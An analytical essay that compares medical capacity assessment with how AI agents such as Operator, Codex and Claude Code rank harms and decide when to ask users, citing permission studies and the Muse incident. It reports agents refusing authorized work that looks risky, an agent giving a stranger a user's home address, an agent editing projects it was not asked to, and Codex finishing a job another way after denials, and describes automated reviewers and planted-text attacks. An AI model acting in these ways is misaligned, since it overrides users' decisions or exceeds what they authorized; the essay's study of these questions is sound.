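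A judge does not always need to settle these disputes. If a man wants to live and refuses antibiotics because he believes the nurses have poisoned them, his death is a harm under both Feinberg's theory and Shiffrin's. The theories disagree about C because she understood what would happen and apparently wanted it. A harmful outcome is therefore good evidence of incapacity when the patient herself would regard it as a harm. When only the assessor regards it as a harm, using it as evidence brings back the outcome test that the Law Commission rejected.

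### What happens to the assessor's values?

The woman with anorexia in *Difficult Capacity Cases* gained the right to decide what to eat after a therapist lowered the estimate of her choking risk. Her case shows how the proposals differ if we assume that her abilities stayed the same throughout.

| Proposal | What the therapist's news could change | How the records would explain an earlier override |
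|---|---|---|
| Ability version | How much ability she needs | She was unable to decide |
| Evidence version | How sure the assessor must be | He was not sure enough that she could decide |
| Pugh's view | How thoroughly staff should assess her | A thorough assessment found her unable to decide |
| Two-step view | Whether staff may override her | She could decide, but the danger justified overriding her |
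| Fogal and Schwan's view | How heavily the danger weighs against her autonomy | Her choice was partly autonomous, but the danger outweighed that |
| Pickering and colleagues' view | Whether her choice is evidence against her | She was unable to decide, partly because her choice was so harmful |

Only Pugh's view can keep the assessor's ranking of harms out of the verdict, and only if the standard of proof is fixed. Even then, the ranking affects which patients the assessor examines closely. Under the two-step view and Fogal and Schwan's view, the ranking still affects the decision to override, but it appears in the records. The woman's doctors then have to explain why their view of the risk should prevail if she says that she would rather risk choking than live on puréed food. If they record only that she is unable to decide, she has to prove that she understands what choking is, even though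 she may never have doubted it.

Staff who used fixed standards of ability and proof would avoid ranking harms in each patient's case. But if they were equally sure of Hansel's and Gretel's abilities, they would have to treat the two alike. They would either let Hansel die of an infection he has partly misunderstood or remove Gretel's toe against her will.

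## How do AI agents decide which actions need permission?

An AI agent that treated every action alike would face the same choice as Hansel's and Gretel's doctors. It would either ask its user before opening each file or delete a company's database without asking. Developers therefore rank actions by how much harm they could do and set a permission threshold, the point at which the agent must ask first or the software blocks the action. The ranking determines whether the agent checks with the user or acts on what it takes to be the user's wishes. None of the systems described here assesses the user's decision-making capacity.

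### Fixed lists

The simplest harm ranking is a list that the developer writes in advance. OpenAI wrote one for Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 that used a web browser to order groceries or book tables. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted users' goals, and the steps Operator might take towards them, by how severely they could harm the user or others and how easy that harm would be to reverse. Buying the wrong shoes would only be a nuisance, but Operator still had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, such as making banking transactions and buying stocks. On certain websites, such as email services, it paused if the user stopped watching.

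Operator asked for confirmation even when the user's instruction was clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells it to delete all the emails under a certain label, and it selects them and asks whether to proceed. This makes sense if the main danger is that the agent has misunderstood. In a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors, including setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. Asking for confirmation lets the user catch errors like this and make the final decision. Refusing a task takes that decision away from the user, and OpenAI decided which tasks were dangerous enough to refuse.

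According to OpenAI, Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also asks before high-impact actions, refuses some tasks and requires supervision on certain sites. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a simpler rule for the company's agent, Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule requires almost no estimate of harm, since it treats posting a birthday greeting and deleting a customer's records alike. But it still reflects an assumption that changing things is more dangerous than reading them. A user might object more to an agent reading her medical letters than to it posting the greeting.

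### Who sets the threshold, and who sets the ranking?

Some products let users choose the threshold while the developer keeps control of the ranking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels of permission for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT:

- ChatGPT always asks.
- It can read without asking, but asks before making changes.
- It can take low-risk actions without asking.
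- It can take any supported action without asking.

Not every user sees all four, and the standard setting for a whole account leaves out the last.

A user who picks the third level chooses how much risk to accept, but OpenAI decides what counts as low risk. An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an invitation, editing a file, making a purchase and sharing health information. Where the controls allow it, a user can choose a different level for each connected account, so she could be stricter about her email than about her calendar. She cannot use these levels to tell ChatGPT that an invitation to her former husband is more dangerous than a purchase. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action without asking her.

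OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, combine product-level policy, which is the same for everyone, with user-level policy, which each user sets. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents that can work on their own. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do by itself and can add "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

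Dots can look for work without being asked. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that a dot searches the user's connected apps in the background with read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a client, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot sees that the price of a television has dropped by $300 since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once she agrees.

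Spending money needs a stronger form of approval. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, so this threshold is probably temporary. Signing in to a website also needs approval, but according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. A user who approves a sign-in is therefore judging the risk of everything the dot might do on that site without asking again, which is harder than judging one purchase.

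### A model of when to ask

The following model is only an illustration, and none of these companies published it. Let *q* be the chance that the user does not want an action, *H* the harm if the agent takes it anyway, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *q* × *H*. If it asks, and she always stops an action she doesn't want, the loss is only *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

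*qH* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old photographs to free up space. It is 98% sure that the user would agree, so *q* is 0.02, and *c* is 1. A developer who has a typical user in mind might set *H* at 20. The expected loss from acting is then 0.4, which is less than *c*, so the agent deletes the folder. The user might set *H* at 200 because the folder holds pictures of her late mother. The expected loss is then 4, so the agent should ask. The developer and the user agree on *q* and *c*, but their values of *H* fall on either side of 50, the point above which the agent should ask.

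Some of this disagreement may be factual. If the developer wrongly assumes that the user has a backup, better information would bring their figures closer. But they could know the same facts and still disagree about how bad it would be to lose the pictures, just as two assessors could disagree about the value of a leg.

The model also produces a sliding scale, on which the more harmful an action would be, the surer the agent must be that the user wants it. The agent may act without asking only if *q* is no more than *c* divided by *H*, which is 5% when *H* is 20 and 0.5% when *H* is 200. If the user has just written "delete the folder of old photographs", *q* might fall to 0.1%, and the agent need not ask even on her own ranking. A list like Operator's requires a question whatever the user has said, so it does not adjust for differences in *q*.

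Any harm from waiting belongs in *c*. If an agent stops to ask about a bill due at midnight while the user is asleep, she incurs a late fee. OpenAI's and Mistral's published lists concern harm from acting, so they would not distinguish this bill from one due next month.

Asking also helps less if users don't read the questions. If the owner of the photographs would notice only one unwanted action in five, a question would prevent an average loss of 0.8 instead of 4, too little to justify the interruption even by her own figures. Anthropic and OpenAI both give inattention as a reason for replacing the user's approval with an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

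### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked before doing either, and users accepted 93% of its requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes permission decisions on the user's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. The first tier, which goes ahead at once, includes reading and searching files, which change nothing, and actions the user has specifically approved in advance. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These also go ahead, because programmers keep a history of their project and can review the changes. Everything else, such as running most commands or changing files elsewhere on the computer, is in the third tier and goes to the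 automated reviewer.

Anthropic has therefore ranked many harms before the reviewer sees anything. It ranks changes that a user can inspect and reverse below changes she may not be able to reverse, and it ranks reading lowest. Anthropic has since qualified the ranking of reading. According to its current documentation, Claude normally asks the user the first time it uses its file tools in auto mode to read something outside the project, and the user can allow or forbid such reading from then on.

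At launch, the reviewer had more than twenty default rules about what to block, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying data or sending it out | Deleting cloud storage in bulk; sending internal data to outsiders |
| Weakening security | Turning off logs; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting things without good reason | Running code from an outside source; searching for passwords to use |
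| Avoiding review or affecting others | Releasing software to the public; changing resources that colleagues share |

The last group mainly protects people other than the user.

The rules are part of a longer set of instructions, much of which is a fixed template that is the same for everyone. The template tells the reviewer how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user has authorized it. For example, if Claude writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge what the program does. The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot argue it into approving something.

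The template sets a narrow standard for authorization. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project, and Claude tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In the model's terms, the request was too vague to make *q* small, and *H* was large because nobody could undo the deletion.

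Users can edit the parts of the instructions that set which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer first checks the "hard denies", which neither an exception nor the user's instructions can override. It then applies ordinary block rules, which an exception or a specific request can override. For example, asking Claude to clean up a project does not authorize it to force-push (overwrite the shared history of the work), but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

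Restrictions can be less specific than approvals. Anthropic states that if a user tells Claude "don't push", the reviewer will block every push, including those it would otherwise allow. But if she says "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the reviewer will still block force-pushes. Even a specific approval normally covers only one action. This resembles the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment, but it is easier to justify because a mistaken approval may destroy work, while a mistaken block usually requires only another attempt.

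The main built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that the reviewer should never approve this, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode. She can still send her own files, but without the agent's help. Users can also replace Anthropic's lists, including the list of hard denies, with their own, though employees cannot remove rules set by their employer. Anthropic's ranking is therefore a default that applies to everyone who doesn't change it.

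The editable parts let users supply some of the values as well as the facts. Until a user names her sensitive systems, the reviewer has to rely on clues, such as the word "production" in a server's name. If she lists a database, she in effect raises *H* for actions that affect it. Such a list comes closer to measuring risk by the person's own values than most capacity assessments do, because she can write down what matters to her before any dispute arises. But she also has to predict what an agent might damage, and few people would think to list, for example, a folder of photographs.

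Anthropic has also changed the ranking since launch. The original rules blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, its official version. The current defaults allow this, although the reviewer still checks what the changes contain. The earlier rule may have interrupted too many people to be worthwhile, or colleagues may have had other protections in place. Either way, a project leader who considered unreviewed changes a serious harm would now need to add a rule to keep the protection she had in March.

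More people now depend on these defaults. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to its current documentation, Claude Code sessions on every plan usually start in auto mode, with a few exceptions, such as organisations with special settings for health data.

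Operator asked the user about a risky action, whereas auto mode usually blocks it and tells Claude why, so that Claude can look for a safer way to do the task. Claude may still ask the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her. She can also review the blocked actions and tell Claude to try one again, but the initial decision normally depends on the reviewer's estimate of the harm rather than on her answer.

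### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can usually edit the user's project but cannot reach the internet. It has to request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in April 2026, that sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user. The paper explains that a different agent should decide because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewing agent considers what the user intended, the surrounding systems, the security policy and the likely effects of the action.

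OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how the system records each decision, with risk rated as low, medium, high or critical and the user's authorization rated as unknown, low, medium or high.

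This applies a sliding scale to authorization. For example, a programmer might ask Codex to "share the test results", and Codex might propose uploading a file of private data to a partner company. The reviewer could reasonably rate the upload as high risk and deny it, because the programmer has not said where the results should go. If she had named the partner's server, the reviewer could approve the same upload, even though its effects would be the same. If the file contained nothing private, the vague request might have been enough.

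When the risk is higher, Auto-review requires clearer evidence that the programmer wants the upload, but it doesn't require more ability from her. This is more like the evidence version of the medical scale than the ability version, except that the evidence concerns her wishes instead of her capacity. A capable person can usually provide this evidence by writing another sentence, but a patient who falls short of a capacity standard may be unable to do anything about it.

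This comparison does not hold for critical risks, because no user instruction is clear enough to authorize the action. Auto-review openly puts these actions beyond the user's authority, which is what Schöne-Seifert feared assessors would do with certain choices. The model would justify an absolute ban only if *H* had no limit or *q* could never be small enough. The second condition is sometimes plausible, for instance when the apparent request might come from text an attacker planted on a web page, but it is less plausible when the user has plainly typed the request herself. A developer can still defend a ban by citing harm to other people, which the model leaves out.

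*prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, a record of a change to OpenAI's open-source code, contains an early version of the reviewer's instructions that handled authorization differently. This version told the reviewer to treat an action as high risk if it would probably delete important data, disrupt services or expose secrets. But if the user had explicitly asked for that exact action, or had approved it after learning of the specific risk, the reviewer was to mark it as low or medium risk, even though permission would not make a deletion any less destructive.

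Recording risk and authorization separately is better because it avoids the kind of confusion Elliott saw in the sliding scale. If a log combines them into a single rating of "low risk", a reader cannot tell whether the action was harmless or the user had accepted the danger. If the log instead shows high risk and high authorization, a colleague can object that the user had no right to accept that danger.

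OpenAI supplies the default policy, but other people can change it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, businesses can replace the section on their own circumstances, and individual users can write their own policy, although their employer's takes precedence. OpenAI (2026) describes requirements for its internal use of Codex that its own staff cannot override. A user can also approve an action that the reviewer has denied, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it reviews the retry, but can still deny the action if the policy does not let users make that decision.

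Codex sends permission requests to users unless they turn on Auto-review. People who keep the default settings in both coding agents therefore usually make these decisions themselves in Codex and leave them to a reviewer in Claude Code.

### Two levels of judgment

| System | Who ranks the harms | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI, in advance | Whether to confirm each listed action, but not refused tasks |
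| Mistral's Work | Mistral, by type of action | Whether to approve each action |
| ChatGPT's app permissions | OpenAI | Which level of risk needs approval |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic's default rules, as the reviewer applies them | What to trust, block or allow, within an employer's rules |
| Codex's Auto-review | OpenAI's default policy, as the reviewer applies it | Whether to use the reviewer and, within an employer's rules, what its policy contains |

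With a fixed list, the developer's staff make the main value judgments before anyone uses the product. An automated reviewer adds a second level of judgment. The early instructions for Codex's reviewer refer to "important" data and "clearly sensitive" information, so a model must decide whether a particular file is important or sensitive. Like Saks's assessor at the bedside, the model applies a general standard to a particular case.

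Unlike the assessor, the reviewer is the same for a very large number of people. This makes it less likely that one user gets a lenient reviewer and another a strict one, as can happen to patients with different psychiatrists. But if the reviewer consistently underrates some kind of harm, it does so for everyone who relies on it, and there is no colleague to give a second opinion.

Anthropic has published a more explicit ranking than either reviewer's policy contains, a scale from 0 to 10 that it used to grade harm in real Claude Code sessions. A fully reversible action within the user's local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic also kept harm and authorization separate, using another scale to measure how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The harm scale suits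 the companies that employ most professional programmers, but it is less clear how it would score deleting the only draft of someone's novel, which would be irreversible but would not harm a company.

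## Do those rankings match what users care about?

Anthropic's severity scale might underrate the loss of a novelist's only draft, but there is little evidence on how often an agent's ranking of harms differs from its user's. None of the studies described here compared people's own rankings of harms with their agent's ranking. Researchers have gathered indirect evidence by asking developers which risks they put first, comparing models' decisions with the opinions of a few annotators, and asking programmers what they would let an agent do. Anthropic has also counted how often users approve the actions its coding agent proposes.

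### What developers put first

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had built agents for people to use directly. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that concerned them most about their product, such as privacy or accountability, and rated how relevant the associated risks were. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them by importance and explain the order.

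The developers mostly explained their rankings in terms of what would make the product succeed. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its job, 13 whether people would adopt it, 12 how badly it could fail once in use, 11 whether it would comply with regulations, and nine whether the risk mattered to clients or current business goals. One developer ranked the exploitation of users' trust last because dealing with it was "much longer along the road map". Many also gave reasons for not reducing risks at all, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider harms, such as lost jobs and lost privacy for the people who use the agent.

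A developer who thinks about the product is often thinking about its users too. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said its mistakes could cost users heavily. The two concerns differ when a harm to the user doesn't hurt the company, for example if an agent passes on something private and the user never finds out.

The conclusion about privacy needs qualifying. Lee and colleagues also published each developer's list of risks, apparently in order of importance. Leaking confidential or personal information is on 16 of the lists and comes first on 13. If the developers had ordered their risks at random, it would have come first on about five. But this category combines users' personal details with companies' trade secrets, and one developer put it first because clients always worry about it. The developers clearly cared about leaks, but the exercise can't show whether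 they cared as much about a user's private life as about a client's files.

IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Lee and colleagues recruited developers who already had experience dealing with risks, so other developers may think more or less about users' privacy. They did not interview the people who use these agents. For comparison, they cite a 2023 survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which privacy and job availability were among the main concerns about AI. The survey covered AI in general and predates the agents described earlier, so it is weak evidence that IBM's developers and their users disagree.

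### Ten models and three students

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the decisions of ten models with those of three computer-science students. Each of the 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The models and the students could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files in her Downloads folder, and the agent is about to move a picture to the Trash. In a matching scenario, it is about to delete the picture permanently.

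The students often disagreed with each other. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the other seven. Their agreement scores were 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Where the students had a majority view, Pochampally counted two kinds of error, shown here as percentages.

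| Model | Acted when the students would not | Did not act when the students would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8 | 25.8 |

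All ten models made both errors, and nine made the first more often than the second. A stricter permission threshold would not be enough to reduce both, because a model would have to change which actions it asks about as well as how often it asks.

The models and the students differed most clearly on actions that the user had not requested. In one pair of scenarios, the agent is about to move a meeting. The user has asked it to do so in the first scenario, but in the second she has only asked it to check her calendar for conflicts and report back. Across 12 such pairs, removing the request made every model 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act. The share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in eight of the 12 pairs most students would still have let the agent go ahead. Pochampally describes the models as treating the lack of a request as a firm limit,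 while the students used their judgment.

The models' strict line is easier for a user to predict, and it would stop an agent from rearranging the week of someone who only wanted a report. The students may have thought that a person who asks about conflicts probably wants them fixed. Neither view is obviously mistaken, and the line depends on what the user authorized rather than how harmful the action would be.

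The models varied much more in how they responded to harm. Increasing the harm from a mistake made them 0 to 65 points less likely to act, and making the action irreversible made them 17 to 63 points less likely. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs. A model can therefore score well on agreement without responding to something most people would consider important.

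These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way. In the remaining pairs about stakes, the effect was 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are too few of these pairs to rank the models, but they suggest that different agents may treat the same instruction quite differently when much is at stake.

Pochampally also found that models' judgments predicted their behavior poorly. When the models carried out 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools, all of them asked the user less often than when they were judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The two tests differed in several ways, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but a developer who asks a model to rank harms can't assume the model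 will act on its answers.

The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally tested three of them on cases where an explicit policy settled whether to act or ask, and they were right at least 97% of the time. If a user can say in advance which actions she wants to approve, a model will probably do as she says, and the mismatches arise mostly in cases she has not thought of.

The three students are not the users of these agents. They are a small group, all with technical training, and they had nothing to lose because the scenarios were about invented people's files and meetings. Even so, they differed enough that Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score varied by up to 25 points depending on which student Pochampally compared it with. A model that seems to match one person's judgment well may match another's poorly, even when both are computer-science students who have read the same 156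 scenarios.

### Authorized work that looks dangerous

An agent can also rate an action as more dangerous than its user does. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 sets of four related tasks that use the same tools. Within each set, they varied whether the task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to do it. A task that looked risky but was authorized might involve an administrator who has approval to delete a batch of old accounts. The researchers ran 14 models and three agent products on all 4,000 tasks.

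GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. At the other extreme, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its restrictions removed completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but avoided unsafe actions in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

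Some of the uncompleted tasks were probably too difficult for the models, so these figures overstate how often they held back out of caution. But in 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure was to handle the forbidden task correctly and fail the matching permitted one, which suggests that caution was a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues reduced this caution by adding a small model that revised an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned during the task. Across ten systems, this raised the completion of permitted tasks by 18 points on average and the blocking of unsafe actions by 5 points, so at least some of the original caution did not make the agents safer.

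The software around a model also affects how cautious it is. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which instructs the model to keep using its tools until the job is done. Users choosing between these products may not realise that their choice affects how cautiously the model acts.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested the decision an agent makes just before it changes something outside itself. It used workplace scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, paired to measure both unsafe actions and unnecessary interruptions. According to Pochampally, the study found that models wrongly held back authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

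This seems to conflict with Pochampally's result that most of the ten models were too willing to act by the students' standard. The difference is probably due to the scenarios. Most of Pochampally's involve ordinary actions, such as moving a file or a meeting, which a user might or might not want to be asked about, while Yang and colleagues deliberately made permitted tasks resemble misuse. Agents may act too readily on ordinary tasks and hold back too much on tasks that look alarming, but the studies used different models and different standards of correctness, so nobody has shown both tendencies in a single agent.

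The administrator in the example above would find this frustrating. She has the authority to delete the accounts, and she may have weighed the risks more carefully than the agent could. If the agent refuses because bulk deletion looks like sabotage, it puts its own impression of the danger ahead of her decision.

### What programmers say they would allow

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

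In some respects, their answers match the rankings that developers have built into their products. Almost all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Most were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment (82%) or when access was clearly limited (81%). 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 77% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Several interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, which is one of the main factors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's rankings.

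The answers about what respondents would never allow are less reassuring. The most common was access to sensitive data (62%), followed by access to email or other personal information (59%) and full administrative control of the computer (56%). Only 23% said they would never let an agent delete something. Many of these people object more firmly to an agent reading the wrong thing than to one deleting something.

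This is a problem for rules like Mistral's, which treat reading as safer than changing things. Claude Code's check on reading outside the project is closer to what these respondents want, although a project can contain private files too. A developer can reply that the damage comes when the agent sends the information somewhere, which a separate rule covers. But some of the interviewees did not want their data to reach the company that runs the agent, and the data may already be there by the time the agent has read it.

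The respondents also disagreed with one another, so no setting that a developer chose for everyone could satisfy them all. Although 56% would never give an agent full administrative control, the rest did not rule it out. About a fifth wanted the agent to ask for permission every time, while another fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee would not let Claude change any settings on the computer, and another was happy to leave an agent running tests with little supervision. Nearly a third said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so a single ranking may not suit even one person all the time.

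Of the respondents, 67% were less willing to allow something that did not fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the user did not want. A ranking of actions by type cannot capture this, because whether a user objects to a file edit can depend on the project.

Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After another interviewee rejected several of Codex's requests, Codex stopped asking and finished the job another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. A person who won't let an agent open a file of passwords may object to opening that file or to anything involving her passwords, and clicking "deny" does not tell the agent which.

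These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people who say they would never share their email with an agent may share it once doing so is useful. The survey's options also came from the interviews, so respondents had little chance to mention a harm that none of the 18 interviewees had thought of. And programmers know much more about what a command might do than most people who ask an agent to book a table.

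Salerno and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ting Yan which suggests that users are not better protected when they write their own rules. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, using individual approvals, an automated reviewer, or rules they had written about consequences. The rules stopped fewer of the actions in which the agent overstepped its authority than either other method. In most of their rules, participants told the agent to ask them, and they then approved most of the overstepping themselves. People may know what they care about but fail to recognise it in a request they receive during a busy day.

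### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Users can approve a request without agreeing that the action is safe, so the high approval rate isn't enough to establish that they and the agent almost always agree about safety.

But the approval rate can't show that. Suppose a programmer rejects 30 of 1,000 requests. She may have read every request and objected to only 30. Or she may have read only 15% of them and missed 170 others that she would have objected to. The approval rate is 97% either way.

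Anthropic favours the second explanation, and thinks many users approve requests by reflex. Salerno and colleagues' survey gives this some support, since a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and only 48% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. If an agent used this interviewee's clicks to learn which actions were acceptable, it would be learning partly from approvals given out of fatigue.

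A third possibility is that the requests are about the wrong things. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree with it. They may care more about how Claude intends to do the job than about whether it may run a particular command. However, people can reject a plan because it is clumsy, without thinking it would do any harm. Plans probably also appear less often than permission requests, so users may have more patience for them. The gap between 3% and 39% shows that users' attention depends on what they are asked, but not that they and Anthropic rank harms differently.

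Anthropic also tested attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, whereas auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A command does not become safer because it arrives later in a session, so this decline is good evidence of inattention. The overall rejection rate may be lower than in ordinary work because the testers' own projects were not at risk.

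Anthropic does not report giving the testers any say in what counted as dangerous. This hardly matters for clearly dangerous commands, which almost anyone who understood them would want to stop. The reviewer also blocked all but six of the 143 commands that testers rejected, so there was little sign of a disagreement about values. But the experiment could not have revealed one, because it tested harms that its designers already recognised and did not include commands that would worry only a particular user. It shows that the reviewer is much better than a distracted person at catching harms they would agree on.

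The same limitation affects Anthropic's study of real sessions, which used the 0-to-10 severity scale. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. It found harmful actions that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

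Anthropic defined the scale, a model applied it, and Anthropic's systems selected the sessions. If the scale, the model and the selection all give too little weight to some kind of harm, such as the loss of a personal file that no company depends on, that harm will be missing from the results for both modes. The comparison could then favour auto mode even if users would have graded the sessions differently, and Anthropic does not report asking users to grade them.

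Users' settings are also ambiguous evidence of what they care about. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some of these users may think Anthropic's ranking exaggerates the danger, while others may agree with it but be tired of the questions.

### Muse and the home address

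In September 2026, an agent seems to have treated an action as routine when its user would have wanted to approve it. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted a buyer's offer, given him Robb's home address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about any of this.

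According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse is supposed to require approval for more sensitive actions and proceed with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. Meta's executives said that if it asked about every small action, people would approve requests by reflex. A person or a model therefore has to classify actions, such as giving out an address, as sensitive or not.

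Meta's ranking may not have been at fault. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote a few days after Robb's posts that Meta was investigating, and that Muse might have exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had. If it exceeded them, the incident was a malfunction and shows little about how Meta ranks harms. Otherwise, Muse was allowed to give a stranger Robb's address as an ordinary part of selling a keyboard.

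A developer might understandably allow this, because people who sell things online often give buyers their address and most of them come to no harm. Each of Muse's steps was also fairly minor on its own, since sellers accept offers, arrange collections and confirm that they are at home every day. The harm came from the combination, which sent a stranger to a man's house at night without his knowledge. A system that rates one action at a time could approve every step and miss the harm.

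Robb and the buyer made peace, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Another seller might have had more to lose. A woman who has moved to escape a violent former husband might rather lose every file on her computer than have an agent give out her address, and the agent could not learn this from her advertisement for a keyboard.

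## Is it paternalism when an agent applies its developer's ranking of harms?

Muse did things on Matt Robb's behalf that he says he never agreed to. It did not stop him from doing anything, so his complaint differs from that of a patient whose doctors overrule her refusal. Whether an agent treats its user paternalistically therefore depends on what it does after it or its developer has ranked an action.

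### Ask, block, refuse or act

Suppose a user tells her agent to delete a folder of old photographs that she hasn't backed up. The agent could refuse or ask whether she is sure, or an automated reviewer could block the deletion. If she had only told the agent to free up some space, it might delete the folder without asking, because its developer rated removing old files as minor.

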